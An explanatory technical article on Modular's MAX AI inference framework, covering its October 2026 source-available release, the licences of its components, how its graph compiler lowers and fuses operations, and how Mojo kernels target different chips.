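# Modular's MAX AI stack and its release as source-available software

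## What Modular released in October 2026

MAX is a framework for running AI models, made by Modular, a software company owned by the chipmaker Qualcomm. It translates a trained model, such as the network behind a chatbot, into instructions for a particular chip, then runs the model to answer users' requests. On 22 October 2026 Modular published the source code of the parts of MAX it had kept closed: the graph compiler, the runtime and the hardware backends, including those for CPUs and GPUs. The code came with a new licence, the MAX License, which allows anyone to read it, change it and build commercial products on it, but is not an open source licence.

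Frameworks like this exist because AI chips differ. NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and Google's TPUs (its own AI chips) have different instructions and move data differently, so low-level code tuned for one is of little use on another. Abdul Dakkak, Modular's chief scientist, blamed this on the lowest layer of AI software. In *The Modular Platform* (2026), he described that layer as old technology that is tied to single vendors' hardware and pushes complexity into everything above it. Modular's alternative is one software stack that runs on chips from several makers.

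Chris Lattner and Tim Davis, two former Google engineers, founded Modular in 2022, as FOSS Force reported. Lattner had earlier started the programming language Swift and LLVM, a widely used open source toolkit for building compilers. Modular has three main products. Mojo is a programming language with a syntax close to Python's, for writing fast code on CPUs, GPUs and other AI chips. MAX is the framework, and Modular's engineers write its innermost routines in Mojo. Modular Cloud is a hosted service through which Modular sells access to models running on this software. Qualcomm completed its purchase of the company on 29 July 2026, according to *Qualcomm opens Mojo to challenge CUDA* (Peddie, 2026).

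In its October announcement, *MAX is now source available and open to everyone*, Modular presented the release as the end of a gradual opening that began in 2024. The company also invited outside contributions, starting with bug fixes, and promised an alliance of developers and hardware vendors within a few months. The code was released with MAX 26.7 and is in the `max` directory of Modular's public GitHub repository, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Релиз языка программирования Mojo 1.2 и публикация кода движка MAX Framework* (2026). Version 26.7 was otherwise an ordinary update that added support for a few more models and faster execution on recent NVIDIA and AMD GPUs.

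### One request on its way through the stack

When someone types a question into an application that runs a language model on MAX, the application sends the text to the **model server**, a program that receives requests over the network. MAX's server accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's programming interface, so an application built for OpenAI's models needs little change.

A language model works on numbers, so the server splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. It then groups the request with others into a batch, because a chip spends less time on each request when it processes many together. Batching also means that a fault in one user's request can affect other users. Modular's *MAX nightly* (2026), a list of changes from late October, includes a fix for one such fault, in which a single request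 containing a token number outside the vocabulary made its whole batch fail.

The model itself enters MAX as a **graph**, which is a model written as a network of operations with tensors flowing between them. A tensor is an array of numbers. Modular's *Graph overview* illustrates the idea with one small layer of a neural network, made of three operations. The first multiplies the input *x* by a table of weights *W*, the numbers that the model learned in training. The next operation adds a further set of learned numbers, *b*, and the last one, called ReLU, replaces every negative result with zero. In one line:

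*y* = max(0, *xW* + *b*)

While a developer's program builds this graph, MAX records each operation as a node without running it. The tensors between the nodes are placeholders that have a shape, a number format and a device but no data. The graph of a full language model has the same form but far more nodes.

The **graph compiler** turns the graph into optimised code for specific hardware. *Modular MAX's JIT Graph Compiler* (LLVM, 2025), a conference abstract, describes it as a just-in-time compiler built on MLIR, an open source toolkit for building compilers that represent a program at several levels of detail. A just-in-time compiler runs on the user's machine when a program needs the model, so the code can suit that machine's chip.

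One of the compiler's main optimisations is fusion, which merges several operations into one routine. Without fusion, a chip computing the small layer above would write the product *xW* to memory, read it back to add *b*, write the sum, and read that back to set the negative numbers to zero. With fusion, it does all three steps in one pass and writes only *y*. Addition and ReLU need so little arithmetic that the trips to memory usually take longer than the calculation. The compiler also plans where in memory each tensor will go and when a later tensor can reuse an earlier one's space.

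**Kernels** are the routines that do the arithmetic on a chip, and are unrelated to operating-system kernels. Each carries out one operation or several fused ones. Good kernels are hard to write because the fastest way to multiply two tables of numbers depends on the chip's memory and special circuits. When Modular opened its kernel library in May 2025, the library had kernels for various CPUs and for NVIDIA GPUs as different as the small Jetson Orin Nano and the H100, a data-centre chip.

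A **hardware backend** is the code that adapts the compiler and the runtime to one family of chips. The graph for the small layer is the same for an AMD GPU and an ordinary CPU, but the final instructions differ, as do the commands for reserving memory on the device and starting work there. Because the backends handle these differences, model developers don't have to write a separate version for every chip.

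The **runtime** loads the compiled model, manages memory and launches the kernels. It first runs the model on the user's whole question, which produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick the next token, then runs the model again with that token added. In the simplest case, an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 runs, all using the same compiled code. MAX therefore compiles the graph once, beforehand, and can take some time to do it well. After the last token, the server converts the tokens back into text and returns the answer.

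A short Python program in *Graph overview* shows most of this sequence. It describes a graph with a single operation, ReLU, on five numbers, passes the graph to an `InferenceSession` object for compilation, and loads the result. It then runs the result on 1, −2, 3, −4 and 5, which gives 1, 0, 3, 0 and 5. The Python side of these calls had been public for almost a year before the October release. Modular (2025) announced in November 2025 that the whole Python interface to MAX was open source, and Modular's forum post *Open-sourcing all of the MAX Python API* lists `engine` and `driver`, which this program uses, among the last modules to appear.

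But to compile a graph, the Python code calls the graph compiler, whose source Modular did not publish until October 2026. Before then, a developer with a slow model could read the kernel library and the code that built the graph, but not the compiler that connects them.

### The components and their licences

Two licences cover the stack. The older code is under Apache 2.0, a permissive open source licence, with additions called the LLVM exceptions. SiliconANGLE's *Modular open-sources its Mojo AI programming language's core components* (2024), published when the first part of Mojo appeared, explained that these exceptions make the code easier to combine with software under GPL2, the Linux kernel's licence. Modular chose the same terms for the Mojo compiler in August 2026. Modular's *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* argued that the exceptions also give people more freedom to distribute programs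 they compile with Mojo. The graph compiler, runtime and backends released in October 2026 are under the MAX License.

| Component | What it does | Date of publication | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | Receives requests, converts text to tokens, forms batches | 2025, in stages | Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions before October 2026; current licence unconfirmed |
| Model definitions | Describe particular models in a form that MAX can run | 2025, in stages | Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions before October 2026; current licence unconfirmed |
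| Python interface | Lets developers build, compile and run graphs from Python | 2025, complete by 20 November | Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions before October 2026; current licence unconfirmed |
| Graph compiler | Turns a graph into optimised code for given hardware | 22 October 2026 | MAX License |
| Kernel library | Carries out the operations on the chip | 6 May 2025 | Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions |
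| Runtime | Loads the compiled model, manages memory, launches kernels | 22 October 2026 | MAX License |
| Backends for CPUs and GPUs | Adapt the compiler and runtime to each chip family | 22 October 2026 | MAX License |
| Backends for other accelerators | Do the same for chips such as Google's TPUs | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Mojo standard library | Supplies the basic building blocks for Mojo programs | First part 28 March 2024, the whole 6 May 2025 | Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions |
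| Mojo compiler and tools | Turn Mojo code, including the kernels, into machine code | 18 August 2026 | Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions |

The files for the server, the model definitions and the Python interface probably all still carry the Apache 2.0 terms, but this has not been confirmed. Before the October release, Modular stated in the repository's README that its contents as a whole were under Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions, and in October the company still called its models and serving infrastructure open source. The terms for a particular component can be checked in its accompanying LICENSE file or header, because under the MAX License, separately licensed parts keep their own terms, which prevail in a conflict.

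In the table, an accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic that is neither a CPU nor a GPU. At its conference in August, Modular announced support for Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and two Qualcomm products, the Cloud AI 100 and Dragonfly. *ModCon 2026* (2026) called these chips a much harder test of portability than GPUs. When Modular described the published backends in October, it named only CPUs and GPUs. Its wording does not rule out the others, but a chipmaker hoping to model its own backend on the TPU code should first check that the code is in the release.

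The licence label on a ready-built package can also differ from the licence on its source code. In November 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue page with data on the repository, listed the downloadable packages `mojo` and `mojo-compiler` under a "MAX Platform" software licence, although the source code of both is under Apache 2.0. The label may just be out of date. Still, most people install packages rather than build from source, and these two had about 76,000 downloads in a month, compared with roughly 5,900 for `max`.

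### Why "complete" does not mean open source

Modular announced that "the complete MAX source code" was now public. Publishing source code lets people read it, which is only part of what open source means. The usual standard is the Open Source Definition, maintained by the nonprofit Open Source Initiative. It requires licences to let anyone use the software for any purpose, change it, and pass it on as source code, with or without changes. "Source available" is a looser term for software whose owner has published the source for reading, and often for modification, under terms more restrictive than open source. How restrictive those terms are varies greatly between licences.

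The MAX License is one of the more generous source-available licences. It requires no fees or royalties and allows commercial products. It falls short of the Open Source Definition mainly because people may redistribute modified versions of MAX only as object code, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. The licence makes an exception for public copies of the repository made to contribute changes to a Modular project.

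The kernel library is under Apache 2.0, so an engineer at a chip company who speeds up a matrix multiplication kernel can publish the source code anywhere, and a rival company may use it and improve it further. An engineer who improves the graph compiler can ship it in a commercial product and publish the source as a proposed contribution to Modular, but can't publish it as the start of an independent compiler project. If a group of users disagreed with Modular over the direction of Mojo, they could continue developing the language in public themselves, but they couldn't do the same with the graph compiler.

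Modular itself calls the release "source available" and has been open about how that differs from open source. It defends the narrower terms by arguing that MAX is supposed to give programmers one way to target all hardware, which would be much harder if every platform developed its own incompatible version.

Much of the stack is open source, but the narrower MAX License still applies to most users because it covers the graph compiler and the runtime, which are needed to run a whole model on MAX. A team that only wants fast kernels can avoid that licence by compiling the kernel library with the open source Mojo compiler.

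## The graph compiler: from a model to executable code

The graph compiler takes a model's graph and a package of kernels and produces a file of executable code for a particular machine. One of Modular's engineers explained the compiler's design at the LLVM Developers' Meeting a year before the company published its source. The slides for that talk, *MAX's JIT Graph Compiler* (Boulala, 2025), follow a small layer like *y* = max(0, *xW* + *b*) through each stage of compilation.

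### From Python code to a graph

MAX has two programming styles for building a graph. In the explicit style, a developer opens a `Graph` object, declares the inputs, applies operations to them and marks the outputs. For the small layer, the core of the program looks like this:

```python
x_type = TensorType(DType.bfloat16, ("batch", 4096), device=gpu)
w_type = TensorType(DType.bfloat16, (4096, 4096), device=gpu)
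b_type = TensorType(DType.bfloat16, (4096,), device=gpu)

with Graph("layer", input_types=[x_type, w_type, b_type]) as graph:
    x, w, b = graph.inputs
    graph.output(ops.relu(ops.matmul(x, w) + b))
```

The numbers here are in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, and `"batch"` stands for a size the developer leaves open. A real program would load *W* and *b* from the model's weight files instead of declaring them as inputs.

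Python executes these lines only once, while MAX records the graph, so the graph does not contain ordinary Python control flow. A loop over 32 layers adds 32 copies of the layer to the graph, and an `if` adds only the branch that Python took during construction. To choose between two paths while the model runs, the developer must use a dedicated graph operation. The developer also cannot print an intermediate value to find a bug, because there is no value yet. Modular acknowledges that this slows down experiments, but considers the explicit style useful for custom operations and for graphs with several outputs.

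In the eager style, the developer applies operations to `Tensor` objects and gets each result immediately, as in PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models. In the background, MAX still collects operations into a small graph, which it runs when the program needs a value. Repeating this for every operation takes time, so for production the developer groups the operations into a `Module` and calls `compile()`, which records the whole computation as one graph.

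Eager code in MAX was slow at first because even a tiny graph had to go through the full compiler before it could run. When Modular presented eager mode in version 26.1, it admitted that it was still working on compile time. To address the problem, it built an interpreter that runs a graph one operation at a time without compiling the whole graph. Modular reported that by version 26.3 the interpreter covered every operation available in eager mode.

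A model should give nearly the same answers in both modes, but they may not be identical. In the forum thread *MAX 26.1*, which dates from before the interpreter was complete, a Modular employee explained that eager and compiled code use the same Mojo kernels but that MAX may fuse them differently. Fusion can change the last digits of a result because a separate kernel rounds its output to 16 bits before storing it, while a fused kernel can carry the extra digits into the next operation.

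PyTorch's own compiler, `torch.compile`, instead captures its graph from eager code. A component called TorchDynamo extracts the graph from the Python bytecode as the program runs. This works on many existing models with almost no changes. But when TorchDynamo reaches code it cannot translate, such as an `if` that depends on a number inside a tensor, it ends the graph, lets Python run that code, and starts a second graph afterwards. The compiler cannot optimise across this graph break, and developers often introduce one without noticing. MAX relies less on this kind of capture because the developer builds the graph more explicitly, but breaks can still occur in its eager style if the developer leaves control flow to Python.

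### Sizes unknown until the model runs

A chat server's operator can't predict how many requests will share a batch or how long each question will be. If the compiled code worked for only one size, every new size would require another compilation. MAX therefore lets the developer give a dimension a name instead of a fixed size. Modular's *Dim* reference page distinguishes static dimensions, such as 4096, from symbolic ones, such as `"batch"`. A dimension can also be algebraic, meaning an expression made from symbolic dimensions. For example, joining a sequence of length `old` to one of length `new` gives a sequence of length `old + new`.

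If two tensors both have a dimension called `batch`, the two sizes must be equal when the model runs, and the compiler can rely on this before the size is known. In the small layer, the product *xW* and the output *y* both have the shape `batch` × 4096, so they need the same amount of memory whatever the value of `batch`. According to Modular's *SymbolicDim*, such hints can often bring important speedups. The dimension names stay in the compiler's internal code, where the type of *y* would be `!mo.tensor<[batch, 4096], bf16>`.

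The compiler can still optimise more aggressively when it knows sizes in advance. If a kernel's width is always 4096, the compiler can divide the work into equal blocks and omit the code for a partly filled block at the edge. Developers therefore have good reason to leave a size unspecified only if it varies. In a language model, the sizes that vary are mostly the batch size and the text length, since the weights keep their shape.

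### The lowering sequence

Lowering means translating a program from a more abstract form to one closer to the machine. MAX lowers a graph through four MLIR dialects, each a set of operations and types for one level of detail, and then writes a file in its own format. A Modular employee listed the order in a forum thread, *The difference between the rmo dialect and the mo dialect*. Boulala described the same stages but spelled out some of the abbreviations differently.

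| Stage | Name in the slides | Name on the forum | What the program consists of at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMO | (Relaxed) Modular Operators | Relaxed MO | Model operations with lenient rules about shapes |
| MO | Modular Operators | Modular Operators | A small set of basic operations with strict rules |
| MOGG | Modular Graph Generators | Modular Generators | Kernels, with other operations fused into them |
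| MGP | Modular Glue Primitives | Modular Primitives | Size calculations, memory commands and kernel launches |
| MEF | Modular Executable Format | Modular Execution Format | Executable kernels and the order in which they run |

RMO is the form closest to the Python code, and Modular designed it for people to use. Its operations accept inputs that do not quite match, such as a matrix and a single number to add to it. The compiler lowers each operation to one or more MO operations and turns rules about shapes into run-time checks. For example, a matrix product *xW* needs *x* to have as many columns as *W* has rows. In the program above, both numbers are 4096, so the compiler can drop the check. If the developer had given the two sizes different names, the compiler would have to keep it.

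MO has only 135 operations, and Boulala compared it to RISC, a style of processor with few and simple instructions. Here is his example in MO, shortened and with the values renamed to match the layer:

```
%product = mo.matmul(%x, %W)
%spread  = mo.static.broadcast_to(%b)
%sum     = mo.add(%product, %spread)
%y       = mo.relu(%sum)
```

The second line expands the bias to the shape of the product, because `mo.add` only works on tensors of the same shape. This strictness makes MO tedious to read and write, but it makes optimisation easier because a rule that simplifies additions does not have to handle every combination of shapes.

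The compiler works out the shape of every intermediate tensor in the MO graph and simplifies expressions that contain symbolic sizes. It also performs constant folding, computing in advance any operation whose inputs are fixed. Operations that change existing data instead of producing new data must keep their order. MO enforces this order with "chains", values that carry no numbers but that one operation produces and the next one requires. The resulting graph is simpler, but the multiplication, the addition and the ReLU are still separate operations.

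MOGG is the stage where fusion happens. The compiler matches each operation with a kernel and works out which neighbours it can merge into that kernel. It reads what a kernel permits from the kernel's signature, the list of its inputs and outputs with their types. In Boulala's example, the handwritten matrix multiplication kernel declares an output type that allows fusion. With this type, the kernel passes each finished number to a small function instead of simply storing it, and the graph compiler supplies that function. In plain pseudocode, the fused kernel for the layer is:

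```
finish(value, position):
    value = value + bias at position
    value = max(0, value)
    store value in y at position

multiply x by W, calling finish on every result
```

This is called epilogue fusion because the extra work comes after the main calculation. Prologue fusion applies the extra work to a kernel's inputs as the kernel reads them. Elementwise fusion merges operations that treat each number separately, such as the addition and the ReLU. The compiler also avoids copying data when an operation only rearranges it. For example, it stretches the bias over the whole matrix by setting a stride, the distance in memory between one element and the next, to zero. The kernel then rereads the same number, so it doesn't need a full-size copy of the bias.

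The compiler uses only the kernel's signature and has no access to its internal code, so it can attach work at either end of a matrix multiplication but can't rearrange the loops inside. To merge two large operations, someone has to write a combined kernel by hand. In some cases the compiler then recognises the pattern and substitutes the combined kernel. Modular's *MAX v26.5* describes one such case in the attention part of language models, where a normalisation step (RMSNorm) comes just before a rotation that encodes each token's position (RoPE). The compiler replaces the pair with one GPU kernel, and since version 26.5 it does so even when the normalisation converts its numbers to 32 bits along the way.

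The compiler generates Mojo source code from the fused form. Boulala's slides show a generated function that calls the handwritten multiplication kernel and contains the addition and ReLU as a small nested function. A second generated function unpacks the inputs, calls the first one and signals when the result is ready. Boulala presented readable output as an advantage because a developer could inspect, debug or even modify it. This part was still unfinished in October 2025.

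MGP describes everything that must happen around the kernels. The code in the slides has an `init` part, which runs when the model is loaded, and an `execute` part, which runs on every pass. In `execute`, the program first reads the actual sizes of the input tensors, which replace the symbolic names from the Python code. The program receives the weights in `init`. A calculation that depends only on the weights gives the same result every time, so the compiler can move it from `execute` to `init`, where it runs once ("runtime constant folding" in the slides). Rearranging a weight matrix into the order a kernel reads it in would be a typical example.

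The compiler also plans memory at this stage. A tensor needs space only from when a kernel writes it until the last kernel that uses it has finished. In a chain of 100 layers, each with a 32 MiB output that only the next layer reads, separate space for every output would take 3,200 MiB. Two 32 MiB blocks are enough if the layers alternate between them. MAX's kernels suit this kind of planning because they write their output to an address passed to them, so the compiler can choose the address. Fusion also saves memory, since an intermediate result that never reaches memory needs no space there.

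The last step turns the program into a MEF file, which holds the executable kernels and the dependencies between them. The runtime loads this file.

### What fusion saves in a worked example

Suppose that *x* and *W* are both 4096 by 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The result then has 4096² = 16,777,216 numbers of two bytes each, or 32 MiB. Without fusion, the chip moves data of this size five times:

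1. The multiplication kernel writes *xW*.
2. The addition kernel reads *xW*.
3. The addition kernel writes *xW* + *b*.
4. The ReLU kernel reads *xW* + *b*.
5. The ReLU kernel writes *y*.

A fused kernel writes only *y*, which saves four transfers, or 128 MiB of memory traffic. Both versions must read *x*, *W* and *b*.

How much that matters depends on the chip. NVIDIA rates the SXM version of its H100 GPU at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Each number in the result takes 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. At those rates:

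time for the multiplication = 137 × 10⁹ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 139 microseconds

time for one transfer = 33.6 × 10⁶ bytes ÷ (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 10 microseconds

Fusion therefore saves about 40 microseconds on a layer whose multiplication takes 139 microseconds. Without fusion, the layer takes about 29% longer, even though the addition and the ReLU together make up less than a thousandth of the arithmetic.

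Real kernels do not reach the rated speed. At 70% of that speed, the multiplication would take about 199 microseconds and the penalty would fall to 20%. The H100 also has a 50-megabyte cache, which may hold part of the result between kernels and speed up some of the transfers. However, three kernels need two more launches than one, and each launch adds a few microseconds unless it overlaps with other work.

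The size of the matrices matters too. For square matrices with *n* rows, 16-bit numbers, *F* operations per second and a bandwidth of *B* bytes per second, the four saved transfers take 8*n*²/*B* seconds and the multiplication takes 2*n*³/*F*. The ratio of the two is:

saving ÷ multiplication time = 4*F* / (*nB*)

Doubling *n* to 8192 halves the penalty, to about 14%. Chipmakers tend to raise arithmetic speed faster than bandwidth, which pushes the ratio up again and makes fusion more valuable on newer chips.

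When a language model generates an answer for a single user, one token at a time, *x* has only one row and the result is 8 KiB, so the four transfers take almost no time. Reading *W* takes the chip about 10 microseconds, and fusion helps mainly by avoiding the two extra launches.

The developer chooses the number format, which affects the traffic. Chips usually add up the products in 32-bit precision even when the inputs have 16 bits. In a development build from late October 2026, Modular added an option to keep the 32-bit result of a matrix multiplication instead of rounding it. This preserves accuracy for the next operation but doubles each transfer in the example to 64 MiB, so fusing the operations avoids more traffic.

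### The cost of compiling on the user's machine

MAX ships its kernels in packages, and the just-in-time compiler turns them into machine code. The right code for one matrix multiplication depends on the chip, the number format, the known sizes and any operations the compiler has fused into it. There are so many combinations that Modular could hardly compile them all in advance.

This makes the user wait. For Qwen3-VL-4B, a fairly small model that handles text and images, Modular reported that version 26.5 cut compiling and loading time from 614 seconds to 428 by compiling the image and language parts in parallel. A seven-minute wait matters little for a server that will run for weeks, but it is a serious obstacle for a developer who wants to see the effect of changing a line, or for a service that starts extra machines when traffic suddenly rises.

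Caching shortens compile times from the second run onwards. Boulala listed caches at three levels: the compiled model, the graph compiler's intermediate code and Mojo's intermediate code. If a developer changes one part of a model, the cached compiled model is no longer valid, but the lower-level caches can still save some of the work. In 2025, Modular's *MAX 25.2* reported that better kernel caching had cut compile times by up to 28%. Operators can also run `max warm-cache` to compile a model before the first user arrives. Since version 26.5, a cache filled by a copy of MAX in one directory also works for a copy in another.

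MAX caches compiled models and identifies each one by a key calculated from the inputs to the compilation. Modular's *MAX Nightly 26.5.0.dev2026071500 Released* (2026) disclosed that this key had covered the two built-in kernel packages but not the packages they import, including `linalg`, which holds the linear algebra. A developer could therefore edit a kernel, rebuild, and get the old compiled model without any warning. Modular gave the example of someone benchmarking two versions of a kernel one after the other, who might have measured the same code twice and concluded that the change made no difference. Results of that kind from before July 2026 are worth rechecking unless the tester cleared the cache by hand. The key now covers all Mojo packages that the program can import.

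Since mid-2026, Modular's server has also reported loading time separately for each phase, including building the graph, compiling it and initialising the model, which makes delays easier to analyse. Improvements to the Mojo compiler should shorten loading, because it compiles the kernels. Mojo 1.2, released in October 2026, compiles large packages and large GPU kernels 10 to 13% faster, according to OpenNET.

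### How the design differs from XLA and TorchInductor

In an abstract for LLVM, Boulala called MAX's approach "kernel-first". People write the kernels, and the compiler combines them. In the two best-known alternatives, XLA and TorchInductor, the compiler generates more of the kernel code. XLA is Google's compiler for the frameworks JAX and TensorFlow, and TorchInductor is the part of `torch.compile` that generates code from the captured graph.

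XLA receives a graph of basic mathematical operations and generates machine code for most of them itself, including for combinations that no one has programmed by hand. For matrix multiplication on NVIDIA GPUs, it can either generate a kernel or call one from NVIDIA's libraries. TorchInductor generates kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming, and in C++ for CPUs. By default, it leaves large matrix multiplications to libraries. In a mode that takes longer to compile, it can time Triton versions against the library on the user's machine and keep the fastest.

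In the forum thread *The difference between the rmo dialect and the mo dialect*, the Modular employee was asked which of the two MAX resembles and placed it "a bit in between". Like XLA, MAX produces new kernels by fusion, but it starts from handwritten kernels and does not go as far as XLA. The employee described the graph compiler as "infrastructure for kernel authors".

If a compiler in the worked example calls a library for the multiplication and generates one kernel for the addition and the ReLU, the library writes *xW*, and the generated kernel reads it and writes *y*. That makes three transfers instead of MAX's one and takes about 20 microseconds longer on the H100. NVIDIA's library has a built-in option to add a bias and apply ReLU, which can remove the gap for this layer. MAX's method has an advantage in less common cases, where a researcher follows the multiplication with a new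 function that NVIDIA did not foresee, because MAX's compiler can pass any elementwise function to the kernel. A compiler that generates its own multiplication kernel has the same advantage if that kernel is as fast as the library's.

Compilers that generate most of their code handle new operations poorly. FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention that Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, merges two matrix multiplications with the step between them and reorganises that step mathematically. Compilers of the time did not find it by combining basic operations, so people had to write it by hand. XLA users can plug in a handwritten kernel, but XLA treats it as opaque and does not fuse other operations into it. MAX treats a user's kernel the same way as Modular's own. Fusion depends on the kernel's signature, not on rules built into the compiler for that operation, so the compiler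 can fuse a bias into either kind of kernel, and users can add a kernel without rebuilding the compiler.

Changing input sizes can also force a compiler to recompile a model. JAX has XLA compile a function again for every new combination of input shapes. PyTorch also begins with exact sizes. The technical notes *Symbolic Shapes in torch.compile* explain that this fixes loop limits and block sizes in the generated Triton kernels, and that inputs of many different sizes lead to repeated compilation. When a size changes, PyTorch by default compiles again and allows that size to vary. MAX has the developer name the variable sizes at the start, which avoids unexpected recompilation but takes some planning.

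MAX's own weakness is the amount of human work it requires. In slides comparing "kernel-centric" and "compiler-centric" systems, Boulala conceded that the former have low coverage and do not scale. If nobody has written a matrix multiplication for a new chip, MAX does not generate even a slow one. The employee confirmed in *MAX 26.1* that compilation then fails unless someone has explicitly provided a fallback, and said that users had asked for something gentler. To the employee's knowledge, the compiler chooses between variants of a kernel without estimating their speed or testing them on the user's machine. Modular tunes the kernels beforehand for particular chips and sizes. The results are predictable, but a model with unusual sizes may get a poorly suited kernel where TorchInductor's slower mode might have found a better one.

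The slides also credited kernel-centric systems with fast compilation, but MAX, though kernel-centric, can take minutes to compile on the first run. A system that calls finished library kernels has little to compile, whereas MAX compiles its handwritten kernels from packages on the user's machine. This approach still requires people to write kernels by hand, but it combines handwritten code at the core of each kernel with fusion around it.

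### What outsiders could not inspect before October 2026

By late August 2026, outsiders could read the kernels, the Mojo compiler and the Python code that builds graphs, but Modular had only promised that MAX itself would become source available. The C++ code that lowers the graph, including the fusion rules and the memory planner, was still missing.

A developer could print a graph only in its form before lowering. Setting the variable `MODULAR_MAX_DEBUG` gave more detail about the source of an error in a graph. Modular had tools for inspecting the later stages, but the employee in *MAX 26.1* was not sure how many were available outside the company. Someone with a slow model could measure that two operations ran as separate kernels but could not find out which rule had prevented the compiler from fusing them.

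Users had more freedom to extend MAX than to understand it. They could edit any of the built-in kernels or write new ones, and the compiler would fuse other operations into these kernels if their signatures allowed it. They could not add new kinds of fusion, introduce new basic operations to MO, or change how the compiler assigns memory. If a custom kernel had an argument in the wrong place, the error appeared only while MAX was compiling code it had generated itself. According to Modular, the development build from late October 2026 checks custom kernels as soon as they load and points to the faulty line in the developer's own Mojo file.

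Before version 26.5, the compiler did not use the fused kernel for normalisation and rotation if a model converted its numbers to 32 bits during normalisation. Because the source was closed, the model's developer had to either write a combined kernel and call it explicitly from the graph, or report the problem and wait for Modular to change the fusion rule. With the source available, the developer can find the rule, extend it to cover the conversion and build a modified compiler.

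## Kernels and hardware backends: how one stack serves different chips

The graph compiler treats a matrix multiplication much the same way for every chip until it has to produce code. The result then depends on the kernels and hardware backend for the target chip.

Modular keeps its kernel library in the `max/kernels` directory of the public repository. Modular's *MAX v25.3* explained that the library is also a toolkit for writing new kernels. In August 2026, Modular renamed it the MAX accelerator library and moved most of Mojo's GPU programming functions from the standard library into it.

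### Registering a kernel as an operation

The compiler uses the name of each operation in a graph to find the Mojo code for it. A kernel's author links the two with a decorator, a line above the code that begins with `@` and contains the operation's name. Most of MAX's own operations are listed in one file, `MOGGKernelAPI.mojo`. A Modular employee in the forum thread *MAX 26.1* recommended reading this file first because the other kernels branch off from there.

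Suppose a researcher wants to replace ReLU in the small layer with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. As a custom operation, it looks like this in simplified form:

```mojo
@compiler.register("leaky_relu")
struct LeakyReLU:
    @staticmethod
    def execute[target: StaticString](
        output: OutputTensor, x: InputTensor, ctx: DeviceContext
    ):
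        def leaky[width: Int](i: IndexList) -> SIMD:
            var v = x.load[width](i)
            return max(v, v * 0.01)

        foreach[leaky, target=target](output, ctx)
```

In Mojo, square brackets hold parameters, whose values must be known at compile time, and round brackets hold ordinary arguments, which are passed at run time. The inner function `leaky` does the arithmetic on `width` numbers at once, and `foreach` applies it to the whole tensor, dividing the work to suit the target chip.

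In Python, the researcher gives the graph the path to the directory containing this file and calls `ops.custom` with the name `"leaky_relu"`, the input and the output type. MAX packages the Mojo code, reads the registration and compiles the kernel with the rest of the model, without any change to the graph compiler.

Modular's built-in operations use the same mechanism as custom ones. According to the employee, the two differ mainly in where their code is stored and whether MO, the compiler's dialect of basic operations, officially includes them.

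Custom kernels need maintenance. The employee called the kernel interfaces relatively stable but warned of occasional breaking changes. Modular made a large one in a development build from late October 2026, when it removed `LayoutTensor`, a type that describes how a tensor is arranged in memory, and told developers to use `TileTensor` instead. A company with private kernels for its own chip has to update them for changes like this if it wants to use new versions of MAX.

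### From one kernel to code for one chip

When the graph compiler uses a kernel, it gives the Mojo compiler the target hardware, the number format and any sizes that are already known. For leaky ReLU on a bfloat16 tensor of shape `"batch"` × 4096, the format and the 4096 are fixed during compilation, and the kernel receives the batch size when it runs.

The kernel's code can branch on this information. An ordinary `if` keeps both branches in the program and chooses between them each time it runs. Mojo also has an `if` that the compiler evaluates during compilation, keeping only the chosen branch. A kernel for several chips needs the compile-time `if` because the unused branch may contain instructions that the target chip doesn't have.

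A short function from the library shows how this works. GPU threads run in groups that NVIDIA calls warps, and sometimes all the threads in a warp must reach the same point before they exchange data. Kernels call `syncwarp` for this. Modular displays its source on the MAX product page, and without the type conversions it comes down to the following:

```mojo
fn syncwarp(mask: Int = -1):
    @parameter
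    if is_nvidia_gpu():
        nvvm.bar.warp.sync(mask)   # one barrier instruction
    elif is_amd_gpu():
        return                     # no instruction at all
```

The `@parameter` line makes the compiler evaluate the `if` at compile time. Threads in an AMD warp advance in lock-step and don't need to wait for each other, so the compiler emits no code for `syncwarp` on AMD chips. A larger kernel can call `syncwarp` without handling each chip separately. (The snippet is old enough to use the keyword `fn`, which Modular deprecated in favour of `def` in version 26.2.)

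Branches in Modular's kernels can be much narrower than this and test for particular GPU generations. For instance, the function `_is_sm_100x_or_newer()` checks for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and their successors. If no good Mojo kernel exists yet for an NVIDIA chip, a branch can call NVIDIA's cuBLAS library instead. The employee said outside developers would be welcome to contribute the general fallback that MAX lacks.

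After the branches, the code goes through LLVM or a format based on it, and the routes separate:

| Target | Route to machine code | Main instructions for leaky ReLU on 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| x86 CPU | LLVM writes machine code | `vmulps`, `vmaxps` |
| NVIDIA GPU | LLVM writes PTX, a portable assembly language, and NVIDIA's software translates it for the exact GPU | `mul.f32`, `max.f32` in PTX |
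| AMD GPU | LLVM writes machine code for the exact GPU | `v_mul_f32`, `v_max_f32` |
| Apple GPU | The Mojo compiler writes Apple's intermediate format, AIR, and Apple's Metal software does the rest | Apple's software chooses them |

The arithmetic is the same in every row, a multiplication followed by a maximum. The CPU's `vmaxps` handles eight numbers at once in a 256-bit register, while a GPU spreads the tensor over thousands of threads. For a CPU or an AMD GPU, an engineer can follow the kernel through public code all the way to machine instructions, but NVIDIA and Apple do the final translation in their own proprietary software.

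### What carries over and what engineers rewrite

*Modular and Qualcomm* (Reyes, Handa and colleagues, 2026) describes how the library groups operations into patterns, such as applying a function to every element or adding up a row, and separates the calculation from the schedule, which is the order in which the chip works through the data. Once an engineer has written the elementwise schedule for a chip, all the simple elementwise operations can use it, so moving one such as Leaky ReLU to that chip takes almost no extra work.

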